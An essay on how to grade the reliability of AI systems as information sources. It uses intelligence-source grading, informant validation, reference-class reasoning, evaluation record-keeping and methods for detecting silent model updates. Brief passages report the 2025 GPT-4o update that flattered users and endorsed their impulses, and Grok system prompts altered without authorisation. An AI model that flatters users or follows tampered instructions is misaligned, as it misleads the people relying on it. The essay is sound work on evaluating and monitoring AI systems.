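# Whether an AI source's track record carries over to new versions, prompts and subjects

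## How human sources earn a reliability grade

A source's track record is the number of its statements that someone later checked, along with how many of those proved right. Intelligence services keep such records on their informants, and courts and editors use rougher versions when they decide whether to believe a witness or a contact. A source grade is a letter, number or probability that summarises a track record for someone deciding whether to rely on the source. Organisations now also put factual questions to AI systems, mainly large language models, which are programs trained on very large amounts of text to produce written answers. They naturally want track records and grades for these systems too.

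Suppose an analyst in a customs service has spent a year asking an AI system who owns which cargo ships. She checked 400 of its answers against company registers and found 368 of them, or 92 percent, correct. Then the provider tells her that it has replaced the model. The product has the same name and web page and answers in much the same manner, and she has a new answer that she cannot check before the ship sails. She could keep relying on the 92 percent, discard the record, or give it partial weight. The right choice depends on what the record was evidence about. The grading of human sources is a useful place to begin because intelligence services have had a formal scheme for it since the Second World War.

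### The Admiralty Code

The British Admiralty's Naval Intelligence Division developed a scheme for grading intelligence reports, and NATO doctrine adopted it. An evaluator gives each report a letter from A to F for the reliability of its source and a number from 1 to 6 for the credibility of its content, and is supposed to make the two judgments independently. A probably true report from a usually reliable source gets B2. If nobody can assess the truth of the next report from that source, it gets B6.

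NATO defined each letter in STANAG 2511, a standardisation agreement of January 2003. The table abridges the text as Valentina Dragos transcribed it in a forum post.

| Letter | Label | What the source's past has to look like |
|---|---|---|
| A | Completely reliable | "Tried and trusted"; users can depend on it with confidence |
| B | Usually reliable | Successful in the past, with some element of doubt in a particular case |
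| C | Fairly reliable | Occasionally used in the past; supports some degree of confidence |
| D | Not usually reliable | Used in the past and "more often than not unreliable" |
| E | Unreliable | Used in the past and "unworthy of any confidence" |
| F | Reliability cannot be judged | Not used in the past |

The numbers rate only the item. An item gets a 1 when the evaluator is certain that it comes from a different source than the information already on file, and a 2 when this is in doubt but earlier reporting makes the item likely. It gets a 3 when there is little confirmation but nothing conflicts with the target's known behaviour, a 4 when it tends to conflict with that behaviour, and a 5 when it directly contradicts it. An item gets a 6 when there is nothing to compare it with.

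Every letter except F summarises a source's history, so an unused source gets an F, whatever first impression it makes. F does not rank below E, which means that somebody tried the source and it failed. An evaluator who gave a new source a C because C is in the middle would be reporting experience that does not exist. The Admiralty Code has no letter for a source that is partly the same as before, so the analyst has to grade the replacement model as either a new source or the old one. If it is new, it gets an F and her 400 checks no longer count. If it is the old source, it keeps its B and she vouches for something she has never tried.

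### What lets a human record carry over

Samet's 1975 study for the US Army, *Subjective Interpretation of Reliability and Accuracy Scales for Evaluating Military Intelligence*, describes source reliability as an estimate, based mainly on previous experience, of how often a source's reports turn out to be true. That frequency helps predict whether the next report will be true only if whatever produced the past reports also produces the next one. With a human informant, a few ordinary facts make this so likely that nobody writes them down.

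A human source is the same person from one meeting to the next. She remembers what she reported last time, so her handler can ask how she knew it and correct her if she was wrong. She usually still has the job or friends that gave her access to the information, and she understands the subject about as well as before. She also has a stake in being believed, since she may lose money, protection or standing if the service catches her giving false information. The US Army's later manual, FM 2-22.3, includes some of this in the grade. As reproduced in the encyclopedia article *Intelligence source and information reliability*, the manual reserves the letter A for a source with a history of complete reliability and no doubt about its "authenticity, trustworthiness, or competency". Authenticity here means that the source is who it is supposed to be, which a count of correct reports cannot establish.

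A source's track record is evidence of reliability only on subjects within the source's access and expertise. A dock worker who has been right about forty sailings has shown that he can see the harbour and count ships, but this says very little about whether he can report what the admiral intends. The Admiralty Code nevertheless gives him one letter, which is attached to all his reports, whatever their subject. Samet saw this weakness and suggested that it might be feasible to keep separate reliability ratings for different categories of information from the same frequently used source. Separate ratings matter more for a language model than for the dock worker, because the model will answer questions on almost anything.

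A source's stake in being believed is a weaker reason to trust them than it seems, because people can want to be believed without wanting to be right. A source planning a deception has a strong reason to build a good record first.

### Garbo, or a record built to deceive

Juan Pujol, a Spaniard, spied for Britain under the codename Garbo while German intelligence believed he was spying for Germany. According to *Agent GARBO*, an account by MI5, the British service that ran him, he volunteered to the Germans in Madrid in 1941 and accepted a mission to England. He went to Lisbon instead and wrote his reports from a guidebook, reference books and magazines. He had never seen Britain, and he told his German controller that there were men in Glasgow who "would do anything for a litre of wine". The Germans apparently knew no more about Glasgow than he did, and a source's track record includes only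 the errors its graders can notice.

In April 1942 Pujol moved to London and worked with an MI5 officer, Tomás Harris. By 1944 they had invented 27 sub-agents with full life stories, who supposedly reported from Britain, North Africa and Canada, according to The National Archives' *Double Agent Operations*. MI5's first aim was to make the Germans trust these sub-agents. Before the Allied landings in North Africa in November 1942, one sub-agent reported that a convoy had left the Clyde in Mediterranean camouflage. The letter was postmarked well before the landings, but MI5 had timed it to arrive too late to be useful. Because the report was accurate, a German officer keeping a tally would have had to count it as a success. In their reply, Pujol's German controllers regretted the delay and added that "your last reports were magnificent".

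Early on 6 June 1944, the day of the Normandy landings, Garbo was ready to warn the Germans that the invasion force was about to leave. Their radio operator missed the appointment, and the Germans gave Garbo extra credit for trying. Three days later he sent the message that MI5 had prepared his record to support, reporting that Normandy was a diversion and that the main assault would fall on the Pas de Calais. The Germans believed him and kept two armoured and 19 infantry divisions there throughout July and August. On 29 July they told him that Hitler had awarded him the Iron Cross.

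Garbo fit NATO's wording for a "tried and trusted" source, and the Germans could have reached that judgment without miscounting his accurate reports. But MI5 chose which of his statements would be true. It had him send accurate reports that could not help Germany and saved the falsehood for the one that mattered, so his earlier success was no evidence about the later report. The Germans also failed to mark that decisive report as wrong, even seven weeks after the landings. A record can mislead in much the same way without a deceiver. If a source does well on the questions its users can check and badly on those they cannot, its record will look as good as Garbo's.

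MI5 also changed who was behind the reports, because it wanted to run the network without Pujol's personality in it. During 1944 Garbo supposedly handed direction of the network to his deputy, an invented Venezuelan, and in the last months MI5 officers wrote and transmitted the messages themselves, in English. The Germans came to regard the deputy as an able substitute. They had carried a track record over from one author to another because nothing in the network's name, channel or style gave them a reason to stop.

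### How well the grades work in use

Deceptions on this scale are rare. For most reports that carry an Admiralty code, the question is whether evaluators assign the code sensibly and whether readers understand it.

The oldest figures on how people assign grades come from a US Army field exercise, which Baker, McKendry and Mace described in 1968. Samet reports that pairs in which the letter and number match, such as A1, B2 and C3, made up 87 percent of all ratings. B2 alone, one of 36 possible codes, made up 74 percent. In a follow-on study, officers on an intelligence course differed from the school's answer about half the time when they chose the number, but much less often when they chose the letter. Giving them a step-by-step flow diagram for the decision did not help.

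Some of this matching is reasonable. Samet points out that when an evaluator knows nothing else, the expected accuracy of a report is the reliability of its source. But someone reading a B2 rating then takes the 2 as separate evidence when it may only repeat the B. It is worse if an evaluator scores an item as probably true because it came from a B source, and the service then adds that item to the source's successes, because the grade is then used as evidence for itself. The track record should include only checks that are independent of the source's existing grade.

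Samet's own experiment tested how readers interpret the grades. He gave 37 Army captains, who had nearly finished a career course for military intelligence officers, the same set of paper tasks twice, two weeks apart. In one task, the captains estimated the probability that a report was true given only its source's letter. Their average answers fell in fairly even steps: 0.86 for A, 0.73 for B, 0.57 for C, 0.36 for D and 0.18 for E. Individual captains disagreed widely, with answers for C ("fairly reliable") ranging from 0.40 to 0.80. They agreed much more about order. When Samet ranked the 25 combinations of letter and number by the probability each captain gave them, the average correlation between any two captains' rankings was 0.89.

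When the letter and the number conflicted, the captains mostly followed the number. They gave a confirmed report from an unreliable source (E1) an average probability of 0.75, and an improbable report from a completely reliable source (A5) only 0.38. Lowering the number by one step reduced a report's probability about as much as lowering the letter by two. This seems logical to me, but it also limits what any source grade can do, because direct evidence about a statement, where there is any, should count for more than the history of whoever made it. The letter matters most when, as in the analyst's case, there is no time to confirm the answer.

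Individual captains were also sometimes inconsistent. Kelly, Budescu and colleagues (2025) describe a comparison between two of Samet's tasks. In one, a captain chose which of two camps was more likely to be attacked, given reports with different codes. In the other, he assigned a probability to each code. If he preferred the A3 report to the C1 report in the choice task, he should also have given A3 the higher probability. In about a third of cases the answers were ambiguous (the two probabilities were equal) or contradictory, and the vast majority of captains were inconsistent at least some of the time.

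Kelly and colleagues ran a larger test with 74 intelligence analysts (52 Canadian and 22 British), and then with 175 members of the public in Canada and the United States. Each participant saw six codes with no report attached. For each code, they used sliders from 0 to 100 to rate how accurate, informative and trustworthy information with that code would be, and how likely they would be to use it. They rated everything except trustworthiness twice, so the researchers could measure how much each person's second answer differed from the first.

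Better letters and better numbers both raised participants' ratings in both groups, and a good number helped more when the letter was good too. On most measures, participants gave the letter and the number roughly equal weight, unlike Samet's captains, perhaps because the captains had a concrete event to judge. When rating trustworthiness, however, participants gave more weight to the letter, although the question was about the information, not the source. The accuracy that analysts expected of an item was the only measure that predicted their willingness to use it at every combination of high and low ratings.

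An earlier study by Mandel and colleagues (2023) suggested that people answer less consistently when a code's letter and number conflict, as in A5. Kelly and colleagues suspected that the scoring rule had produced this result, because it favoured extreme answers, which matched codes tend to attract. Under a different rule, the analysts were most consistent on half-matched codes such as A3 and least consistent on matched ones such as A1. The researchers regard the question as open. The similarity between analysts and the public matters more here, because it suggests that professional training does little to give a code a stable meaning for the person reading it.

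Both experiments measured how people interpret the grades, but not whether B sources prove right more often than C sources, which users most need to know. Samet described the missing test in 1975. Of all the reports to which evaluators assign a probability of x percent, x percent should turn out to be true. He expected that it would be very difficult to get raters to pass this test.

### Checking the source again

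A source's grade also goes out of date as people change jobs, fall out with their friends, run short of money or grow too close to the officer who handles them. Agencies that depend on informants therefore have rules for re-examining them. The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the Federal Bureau of Investigation's Management of its Confidential Human Source Validation Processes* (2019) describes how the FBI did this up to May 2019.

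The FBI calls this process validation. The Attorney General's guidelines require the FBI to check a source when it takes them on and every year after that. They also require an enhanced review every five years for any source who has served for more than five consecutive years. A joint committee of the FBI and the Justice Department then decides whether the FBI may keep using most of these long-term sources. If one agent has handled a source for five years, the head of the field office must approve any extension.

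Practice fell well short of this. Nearly half of the long-term sources were awaiting validation in May 2019. The FBI had cut its headquarters validation staff from 213 to 29 in nine years, and for more than a year only one person was assigned to review long-term sources. The reports that did reach the committee were based on an in-depth reading of only one year of the source's file, and they covered the source's contributions without corroborating the information. In a sample of 37 sources who had kept the same agent for at least five years, eight files gave no reason for the extension. The reasons in the other files were mostly trust, rapport and productivity, which an agent who had lost his objectivity would probably give too.

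The reviews still seem to have been worth doing. Between February 2016 and November 2018 the committee made 414 decisions, and in 33 percent of them it asked the FBI to close the source or attached a caveat, question or recommendation. Some of the conditions concerned paperwork and others concerned conduct, so the figure is not a rate of false reporting, but it does show how often reviewing an established source turned up something to act on. A long history gives the grader more evidence but also more reasons to stop checking. FBI officials told the auditors that long service was not a useful sign of risk, but the auditors disagreed and pointed to past failures, among them James "Whitey" Bulger, a long-term informant who committed serious crimes while the FBI was using him.

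A source's file may also show no failures only because nobody recorded them. Validation staff told the auditors that the FBI discouraged them from writing down conclusions and recommendations. Techdirt's *Surprising No One, The FBI's Watchdog Says The Agency Is Handling Its Informants Improperly* (2019) quotes a passage of the audit that gives a motive. Several officials believed that field offices wanted no negative information in a source's file, because prosecutors might have to disclose it and the source might become useless as a witness.

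### The terms for an AI system

The name on a human source's file nearly always refers to one person, but an AI system's name may cover several things that can change separately, so it helps to have a word for each.

A **version** is a release of a model that its developer presents as different from the previous release. A **snapshot** is a version that the provider offers under a dated or numbered identifier and intends to keep unchanged. An **alias** is a model name that the provider can point at a different version, so a user who types the same name in March and October may reach different versions. An **endpoint** is the address at which a provider serves a model, together with the software and hardware that run it. Two companies can serve the same version from different endpoints.

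The **system prompt** is the standing instructions that the provider or operator gives the model before the user's question, such as to be brief or to decline certain subjects. The user often cannot see it. The **configuration** is the full setup that produced an answer: the version, the endpoint, the system prompt, any tools such as web search, the setting for how much the model reasons before it replies, and the form of the question.

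The customs analyst's 400 checks are evidence about the configurations that produced those answers. If she recorded only the product's name, she cannot tell whether the year's answers came from one configuration or a dozen, and the replacement the provider announced may not have been the first.

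## Deciding what an AI track record is a record of

Suppose the customs analyst recorded more than the product's name. One of the 400 answers she checked named a Greek company as the owner of a bulk carrier, and a company register confirmed it. That correct answer counts towards every row of the table below, whose figures are invented.

| What she might be grading | Checked answers | Correct | Rate |
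|---|---|---|---|
| Any model from this developer, including colleagues' checks on its other products | 1,500 | 1,245 | 83% |
| This product | 400 | 368 | 92% |
| This version | 240 | 228 | 95% |
| This snapshot with this system prompt | 150 | 144 | 96% |
| This configuration, asked in English about ships owned through shell companies | 25 | 20 | 80% |

Each row covers a subset of the cases in the row above it, and all the counts are correct. If her next ship belongs to a shell company, the chance of a wrong answer is one in 25 based on the fourth row and one in five based on the last. The error rate rises and then falls as the description narrows, so she cannot be cautious by always choosing the narrowest or the broadest description.

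### The generality problem and the reference class problem

Philosophers know this difficulty from process reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if and only if it comes from a process that reliably leads to true beliefs. Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, ask which process that is. In their example, Smith looks out of a window, sees a maple and comes to believe that there is a maple near the house. The sequence of events in her eyes and brain that caused the belief happened only once. Reliability is a tendency, so only a repeatable type of process can have it, and Smith's sequence belongs to endlessly many types. One type is forming a belief by sight, which is fairly reliable. Another is identifying a maple by its leaves, which is more reliable. A third is classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is generally unreliable, although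 here the obstruction was a window pane. Conee and Feldman say the theory is "radically incomplete" until reliabilists specify which type matters.

They set three conditions for a solution. It must follow a general principle instead of picking a type case by case. The reliability of the types it picks must plausibly match how well justified the beliefs are. And it must describe the process itself without judging the evidence, as the type "belief based on adequate evidence" would. They illustrate the first condition with someone who explains horse races by saying that "the suitable type" of horse wins. This explains nothing if the speaker decides what makes a horse suitable by looking at the winners. A vendor makes the same mistake if it searches its test results for the description with the best success rate and then advertises that rate.

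Everyday types do not meet these conditions. A hasty glance is enough to see a tree in the yard but not to count its leaves. Grouping beliefs by how specific they are does no better, because most people easily recognise a giraffe but mistake a crocodile for an alligator. Adding details such as bright light and a clear view still leaves out whether the viewer is drunk or has ever seen the species. Conee and Feldman also consider scientific categories and context, and conclude that the prospects for a solution are "worse than bleak".

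Bishop (2010), in *Why the Generality Problem Is Everybody's Problem*, replies that every plausible theory of justification faces some version of the problem, which arises whenever someone reflects on a belief and defends it by the reliability of whatever produced it. A source grade defends a belief in this way. Conee (2013), in *The specificity of the generality problem*, disputes this and describes the problem as specific to reliabilism and a few similar views. Either way, a theory of justification needs a rule that picks out the right type in every case, whereas the analyst needs only a description that she fixed before looking at the results and that is specific enough for the decision in front of her.

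Probability theorists call this difficulty the reference class problem. A single case belongs to many classes with different frequencies, and its probability seems to depend on which class one uses. Hans Reichenbach, who named the problem, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. Alan Hájek, in *The Reference Class Problem Is Your Problem Too* (2007), argues that the problem affects every main interpretation of probability, including those that do not define probability as a frequency. He proposes treating all probabilities as conditional. The analyst would then never write "80 percent" without adding "for this configuration, on ships owned through shell companies". The problem is somewhat less serious for an organisation that grades thousands of answers. According to *Resolving the reference class problem at scale*, statistical methods can efficiently reduce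 the problem when someone makes many predictions at once, but they cannot solve it for an individual case.

Nelson Goodman's puzzle about emeralds shows why more checks may not help. An emerald is "grue" if it is first examined before some future date and is green, or if it isn't examined before then and is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, but one first examined after that date can't be both. Similarly, the analyst's 400 checks fit "right about ship owners" reasonably well, and they fit "right about ship owners until the provider changes the model" equally well. The date looks arbitrary for emeralds because nothing happens to them then, but a provider can change its model on a particular day.

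Her checks also fit a narrower description, "right about owners whom a public register lists". She can't distinguish this description from the broader one by doing more register checks, because every case that a register can settle falls under both.

### Reynolds on how far a result reaches

Goodman's answer was to prefer descriptions that people have used successfully in past predictions. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, asks only that evaluators state how they are extending a result, so that others can test the extension. He calls an extension projectible when the evidence from observed cases justifies a conclusion about a stated set of unobserved ones. On this view, no system or test is projectible in general. The same score may be good evidence of how a system will answer similar questions but poor evidence of how it will do professional work.

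Reynolds describes each end of such an inference with a record of five fields:

- **Object:** the thing tested, such as a named model build, or that build plus a search tool and a human reviewer.
- **Population:** the rule that decides which cases count. A label such as "legal tasks" does not qualify, because nobody can use it to decide whether a given case belongs.
- **Conditions:** the prompt, settings, tools and scorer.
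- **Outcome:** what the evaluator recorded, such as a correct answer or an error left in a finished document.
- **Period:** the dates and system version to which the claim applies.

An evaluator fills in one record for the source (the cases already checked) and another for the target (the cases the claim is about). Where the records differ, the evaluator needs separate evidence that the difference does not make the AI less reliable. The analyst's source record would give its population as "ships whose owners a register lists", and her target record would give "ships due to sail before anyone can check". She may have good reason to think that the model does equally well on both, but she can't infer it from her 92 percent, which covers only the first.

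People also combine results from separate studies, and Reynolds's main claim is that an argument built on two sound studies can still be unsound. Suppose a model answers 90 percent of legal questions correctly when the test supplies the texts. In a separate study, lawyers catch 99 percent of the invented citations in memos from an application that searches for cases itself. Reynolds points out that the application could still miss the controlling case in a fifth of its memos. Neither study would show this, because the first didn't test searching and the second counted only invented citations.

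Similarly, vendors of commercial legal research tools advertised "100% hallucination-free linked legal citations" based on how they had built the tools. Magesh and colleagues later tested such tools, and Reynolds reports that two vendors' products hallucinated on more than 17 percent of queries.

Even studies that match in all five fields can mislead in combination. Let B be a system's test score, D whether its draft has a defect, and Z whether a defect remains after a lawyer's review. Then

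P(Z | B) = Σ_d P(Z | D = d, B) × P(D = d | B).

The probability of a defect in the final memo, given a test score, is a sum over the possible states of the draft. Each term multiplies the probability of that state at that score by the chance that the final memo is defective given both the state and the score. A review study usually estimates only P(Z | D), the chance given the state of the draft alone. It is safe to use that estimate in the sum if the score adds no information about the review once the state of the draft is known.

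An invented example shows how this can fail. Lawyers review 200 drafts from each of two systems. The high-scoring system produces 20 defective drafts, and the lawyers catch 12. The low-scoring system produces 100, and they catch 96 because its errors are cruder. Across both systems, they catch 108 of 120 defective drafts, or 90 percent. Applying that rate to the better system predicts that it leaves two uncaught, but it leaves eight, twice as many as the worse system.

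### A law firm's assistant

Reynolds works through the audit with an imaginary employment-law practice in Ontario. A developer reports a high legal-reasoning score for a model. The firm is considering an application that uses the model to search a licensed database and draft short memos, which lawyers then check line by line. It wants memos on whether a termination clause is enforceable and on how much notice of dismissal is reasonable. The object here is the whole arrangement, with every part held fixed, including the database index and the instructions for reviewers.

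The firm tests the application on 200 requests of each kind, one per client file, taken from later files than those used in development. Before the application drafts anything, two lawyers list the authorities that each memo must cite. A memo is defective if a citation does not lead to a real source, if the cited passage does not support the statement attached to it, or if a required authority is missing. The application also drafts each memo a second time after the testers insert similar but irrelevant cases near the top of its search results.

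The firm sets its rule before seeing any results. The firm counts a use as supported if the upper 95 percent confidence bound on the defect rate after review is below 3 percent and no untraceable citation remains. It rejects a use if the lower bound is above 3 percent or any untraceable citation remains. It treats any other result as unresolved. Reynolds made up the following results for illustration.

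| Request and condition | Defective drafts | Defective after review | Bound on final rate | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Termination clause, ordinary search | 38 of 200 | 1 of 200 | upper 2.35% | Supported |
| Termination clause, irrelevant cases added | 46 of 200 | 2 of 200 | upper 3.11% | Unresolved |
| Reasonable notice, ordinary search | 52 of 200 | 18 of 200 | lower 5.90% | Rejected |
| Reasonable notice, irrelevant cases added | 61 of 200 | 24 of 200 | lower 8.41% | Rejected |
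| Either request, later model or database index | none | none | none | Unresolved |

The most useful finding is that the firm can use the application for one kind of request and should not use it for the other, and a single letter grade would hide that. The firm based these verdicts on its own study, not the developer's high score. The study leaves open whether that score means what the developer claims. The firm tested one application with one score, so the score cannot explain why some memos failed and others did not. To learn whether scores predict defects, the firm would have to test several systems on the same requests.

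The example shows how to reason about such results but is not evidence about real legal products. Reynolds also acknowledges that nobody has yet tested whether the audit improves evaluators' decisions. An evaluator can still narrow a failed claim until it passes, so the firm has to write down its request types and its rule first.

### Four things one could grade

Someone grading an AI source will usually assign its track record to the product name, the snapshot, the full configuration, the developer, or the developer's line of models.

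The product name is the easiest to record and often the only thing a user can see. It suits questions about the service as a whole, such as whether to renew a subscription. A subscriber gets whatever versions the provider supplies over the year, so an average over past versions is a reasonable guide if future changes resemble past ones. That average is a poor guide to the next answer. In the first table, the product scored 95 percent on the 240 answers from the current version and 87.5 percent on the 160 before it, so the overall 92 percent matches neither score. Reynolds writes, "Product names and version families don't establish continuity."

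A snapshot is meant to stay the same, so it is a good unit when several offices want to combine their checks or repeat old questions, though they also need to check that it hasn't changed. Its weakness is that the model is only part of what produces an answer. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026), which sets out a shared format for AI test results, points out that the same model can give different results when different companies or software serve it. Results also depend on how testers administer the test. Different test programs gave one older model, LLaMA 65B, scores of 63.7 and 48.8 on the same multiple-choice exam, MMLU. A grader who recorded only the model and the exam would have had to treat this 15-point gap as a change in the model.

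The full configuration avoids both problems and is the natural unit for a system like the law firm's assistant, which does one job in a fixed arrangement. It also produces the smallest records, because each edit to the system prompt creates a new configuration, and an office with a different prompt cannot assume the same grade applies. Users of a public chat service often cannot see the whole configuration. According to Reynolds, evaluators can usually reuse the questions, scoring rules and reference answers after an update, but claims about what the system produces need new evidence after a material change.

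A grade for the developer would still apply after all these changes, and people already grade newspapers this way. A reader who trusts a newspaper's shipping reports keeps trusting them when one reporter leaves. This is sensible because the reader is mostly grading the editorial process, which helped make the old reports accurate and is still in place. Reporters usually leave a few at a time, and a new one's work goes through the same editors and rules about sources. The paper still prints corrections and can still be sued.

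A developer has some of this continuity too. Many of the same people may build the next model with similar methods and data, and the company has a commercial reason to release one that people trust. But a new release can replace the model behind every answer at once, and normally no editor reads an answer before the user does. A newspaper would be in the same position if it replaced all its reporters overnight and printed the new reporters' work unread. The developer tests the new model before release, but this is more like vetting new reporters than editing their articles.

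A developer's history is therefore evidence about its releases, and the sample size is the number of releases. Reynolds makes the general point that "Twenty outputs from one build aren't twenty systems". If four releases scored 88, 93, 91 and 79 percent on 1,000 questions each, the grader has 4,000 checked answers but only four observations of how well this developer's releases turn out. Those four observations can help the grader choose which new model to test first, and they are better than nothing on the day of a release, but they don't justify giving the fifth release the average of the other four as its grade.

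A grader who recorded the full configuration can later combine the entries to grade a snapshot or a product, but can't recover configuration details that weren't recorded. It therefore makes sense to record the configuration wherever possible, and to choose which unit to grade once the decision is known but before looking at the rates.

### What a finer grade costs

Suppose an organisation has checked 1,000 answers from one product and found 900 correct. If the questions are a fair sample, a standard 95 percent interval for the true success rate runs from about 88 to 92 percent. If the answers are divided evenly among five domains and four forms of question, such as open and yes-or-no, each of the 20 combinations has 50 answers. A combination with 45 correct answers also has a success rate of 90 percent, but its interval runs from about 79 to 96 percent.

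Dividing the answers again by two snapshots and two system prompts would leave 12 or 13 in each group. If 11 of 12 were correct, the interval would run from about 65 to 99 percent, which is too wide to be much use as a grade.

Pooling the answers also has a drawback. One of the 20 cells could have only 30 correct answers out of 50 while the others average almost 92 percent, and the total would still be 900. A user whose questions all fall in that cell would expect one error in ten answers and get four. The cell's own figure is more relevant to that user, but it is less precise than the overall figure because it is based on only 50 answers.

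How finely to divide the record therefore depends on how many errors the user can tolerate. Even 50 correct answers out of 50 leave an upper 95 percent bound of 5.8 percent on the error rate. To get below the law firm's limit of 3 percent, a cell needs at least 99 checked answers without an error. Reichenbach's advice to use the narrowest class with reliable statistics requires a limit like this, because "reliable" has no fixed meaning without one. Statistical methods can also use data from other cells to improve the estimate for a cell with few answers, but they need the entries to be kept separate.

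### What to write down for each answer

Batzner and colleagues' format records who ran a test, which model they tested, how they accessed it, the settings, and how they scored the results. An optional companion file holds each prompt, output and reference answer. The project had gathered more than 200,000 summary results by May 2026. The format accepts incomplete records so that old results can be included. *Evaluation Cards* (2026) lists the model's name as compulsory, but the platform that served it and the serving software's name and version as optional. This suits an archive of other people's tests, but an organisation building its own record can require more detail.

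Total scores are not enough, because they can stay the same while individual answers change. Reynolds gives an example with 100 questions, each scored from 0 to 1 before and after some alteration. If 50 scores rise by 0.2 and 50 fall by 0.2, the average change is zero, but the average size of a change is 0.2. He also cites 32 real comparisons in which testers added irrelevant text to exam questions. The median net change was 0.0068, while the median size of the changes to individual questions was 0.0678, about ten times as large.

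The template below records one checked answer per entry. The example is invented.

| Field | What to write | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Identifier | The exact snapshot name, or the alias if that is all the user can see | Examplemodel, snapshot of 11 June 2026 |
| Date | When the system answered | 14 August 2026, 09:20 |
| Endpoint | Who served the model, with what software if known | Developer's own service; software unknown |
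| System prompt | The full text, or a reference to a saved copy | Office prompt 7; provider's own instructions unknown |
| Tools | Each tool the system could use, and whether it used it | Web search available and used |
| Reasoning setting | The chosen level, with any other adjustable settings | High; other settings at default |
| Domain | One entry from a list fixed in advance | Ships owned through shell companies |
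| Question | The exact wording and language, and why this question was selected | "Which company ultimately owns this ship?", in English; every tenth ship that week |
| Answer | The full text, including any doubts the system expressed | Names a company in Piraeus; "fairly confident" |
| How it was checked | Who checked it, when, against what, and the result | Second officer, 2 September, against the company register; correct |

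Graders are likely to forget the reason for selecting a question, which belongs in Reynolds's population field. If the analyst checks only answers that look odd, her record will probably make the system look worse than it is, while checking only those that a register can settle quickly may make it look better. As with human informants, the checker should not know the current grade, so that the check is independent of it.

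A grader who does not know a setting should write "unknown", because someone may later read a blank as the default. Batzner and colleagues' project also never edits an accepted record. It adds corrections and retractions separately, so that later readers can see what changed.

Any claim drawn from these entries belongs on a separate sheet, which Reynolds calls a projectibility declaration. The sheet lists the source and target, the differences that could undermine the claim, the evidence on each, and the events that would reopen the question. The analyst might claim that this snapshot, with office prompt 7 and web search, names the right owner at least 90 percent of the time for ships whose owners appear in a public register. The analyst would then list any change of snapshot, prompt or search tool as a reason to test again.

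## Checking whether the system behind a name has changed

The customs analyst plans to test again whenever the snapshot, the prompt or the search tool changes, so she needs to know when that happens. Providers announce most new versions, but they can also make a **silent update**, changing what they serve under a name without telling users.

### What can change while the name stays the same

- **The version behind an alias.** The provider points the name at a newer release.
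- **Routing.** The provider sends some requests to one model and some to another, for example to a lighter model at busy times.
- **Compressed weights.** A model's weights are the numbers it learned in training. Quantisation stores them less precisely, which makes the model cheaper to run and can change some of its answers.
- **Serving software and hardware.** Different programs and chips round the same calculation differently, which can tip a close choice between two words.
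- **The system prompt.** A provider can rewrite it without touching the model.

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The new version flattered users and endorsed their doubts and impulses, and OpenAI began withdrawing it three days later. In a post on 2 May the company said that its usual tests and a trial with a small group of users had looked good, although some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. It also said that it had not announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle. An analyst who asked "This ship belongs to the Piraeus company, doesn't it?" during those days may have been using a model more inclined to agree than the previous version.

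According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025), modified system prompts reached users of Grok, xAI's chatbot, in three incidents on the social network X in 2025. In February, an instruction told Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, blamed an employee who had not asked for approval. In May, after Grok had brought up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations, xAI reported an unauthorised change that directed it to give a specific response on a political topic. In July, the company blamed a faulty update, live for 16 hours, that made Grok echo users' posts, including extremist ones.

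The February instruction affected the sources Grok used on one subject, so an office that tested Grok on shipping questions would probably have found nothing wrong. A monitor on xAI's API, which other programs use to send requests to a model, would probably have missed all three incidents because the altered prompts were for the bot on X.

Providers can also change a system by accident. In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) cite infrastructure bugs at Anthropic in 2025 that made its Claude models' answers worse. The bugs affected 16 percent of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at their peak, yet went undetected for weeks. If a fault affects 16 percent of requests at random, a spot check of three questions will miss it 59 percent of the time.

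### What providers promise

OpenAI offers snapshots with a date in the name and describes them as a way to lock in one version. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (Huang, 2026) quotes Anthropic's statement that it "does not update the weights or configuration of an existing model ID". The fixed identifiers for the Claude 4.6 generation have no date, so a user cannot always tell a snapshot from an alias by name and has to check the documentation.

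These promises do not cover the whole configuration. According to Huang, Anthropic's documentation says that the request router, the safety classifiers (programs that screen questions and answers) and the sampling logic can still change, and describes the resulting differences as minor.

Providers also retire snapshots. OpenAI and Anthropic publish retirement dates, and Anthropic's policy in 2025 was to give at least 60 days' notice before retiring a public model. Once a model is retired, outsiders normally cannot ask it new questions, so a grader who wants to compare it with its successor has to collect its answers before then.

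### Tracking log probabilities

Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues developed a cheap way to check whether a provider is keeping its promise. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For each token it writes, the model calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary, and the serving software picks one, usually with some randomness. Some providers will return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the text, which gives more information than the chosen token alone. If one model gives "yes" a 70 percent chance and another gives it 60 percent, both will usually answer "yes", but their log probabilities will differ.

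The complication is that an unchanged model does not return exactly the same probabilities each time. The server processes many users' requests together, and the mix affects the arithmetic. Successive requests may also run on different chips. The method therefore compares averages from two periods:

1. Send the single letter "x" and ask for one token in reply, with the log probabilities of the likeliest tokens. Providers return between 5 and 20 of them.
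2. Collect N replies in the first period and N in the second. If a token is missing from one reply's list, enter the lowest value on that list, because the token's true value cannot be higher.
3. Average each token's log probability within each period.
4. Take the absolute difference between each token's two averages, then average these differences over all n tokens. With a and b as the averages in the two periods, the result is S = (1/n) Σ_i |a_i − b_i|.
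5. Pool all the replies, shuffle them into two random groups of N, and calculate S again. Repeat this many times. The share of shuffles in which S is at least as large as the real S is the p-value.

This last step is a permutation test. If nothing has changed, the date of a reply should not matter, and the real S should be similar to the values of S from the shuffled data.

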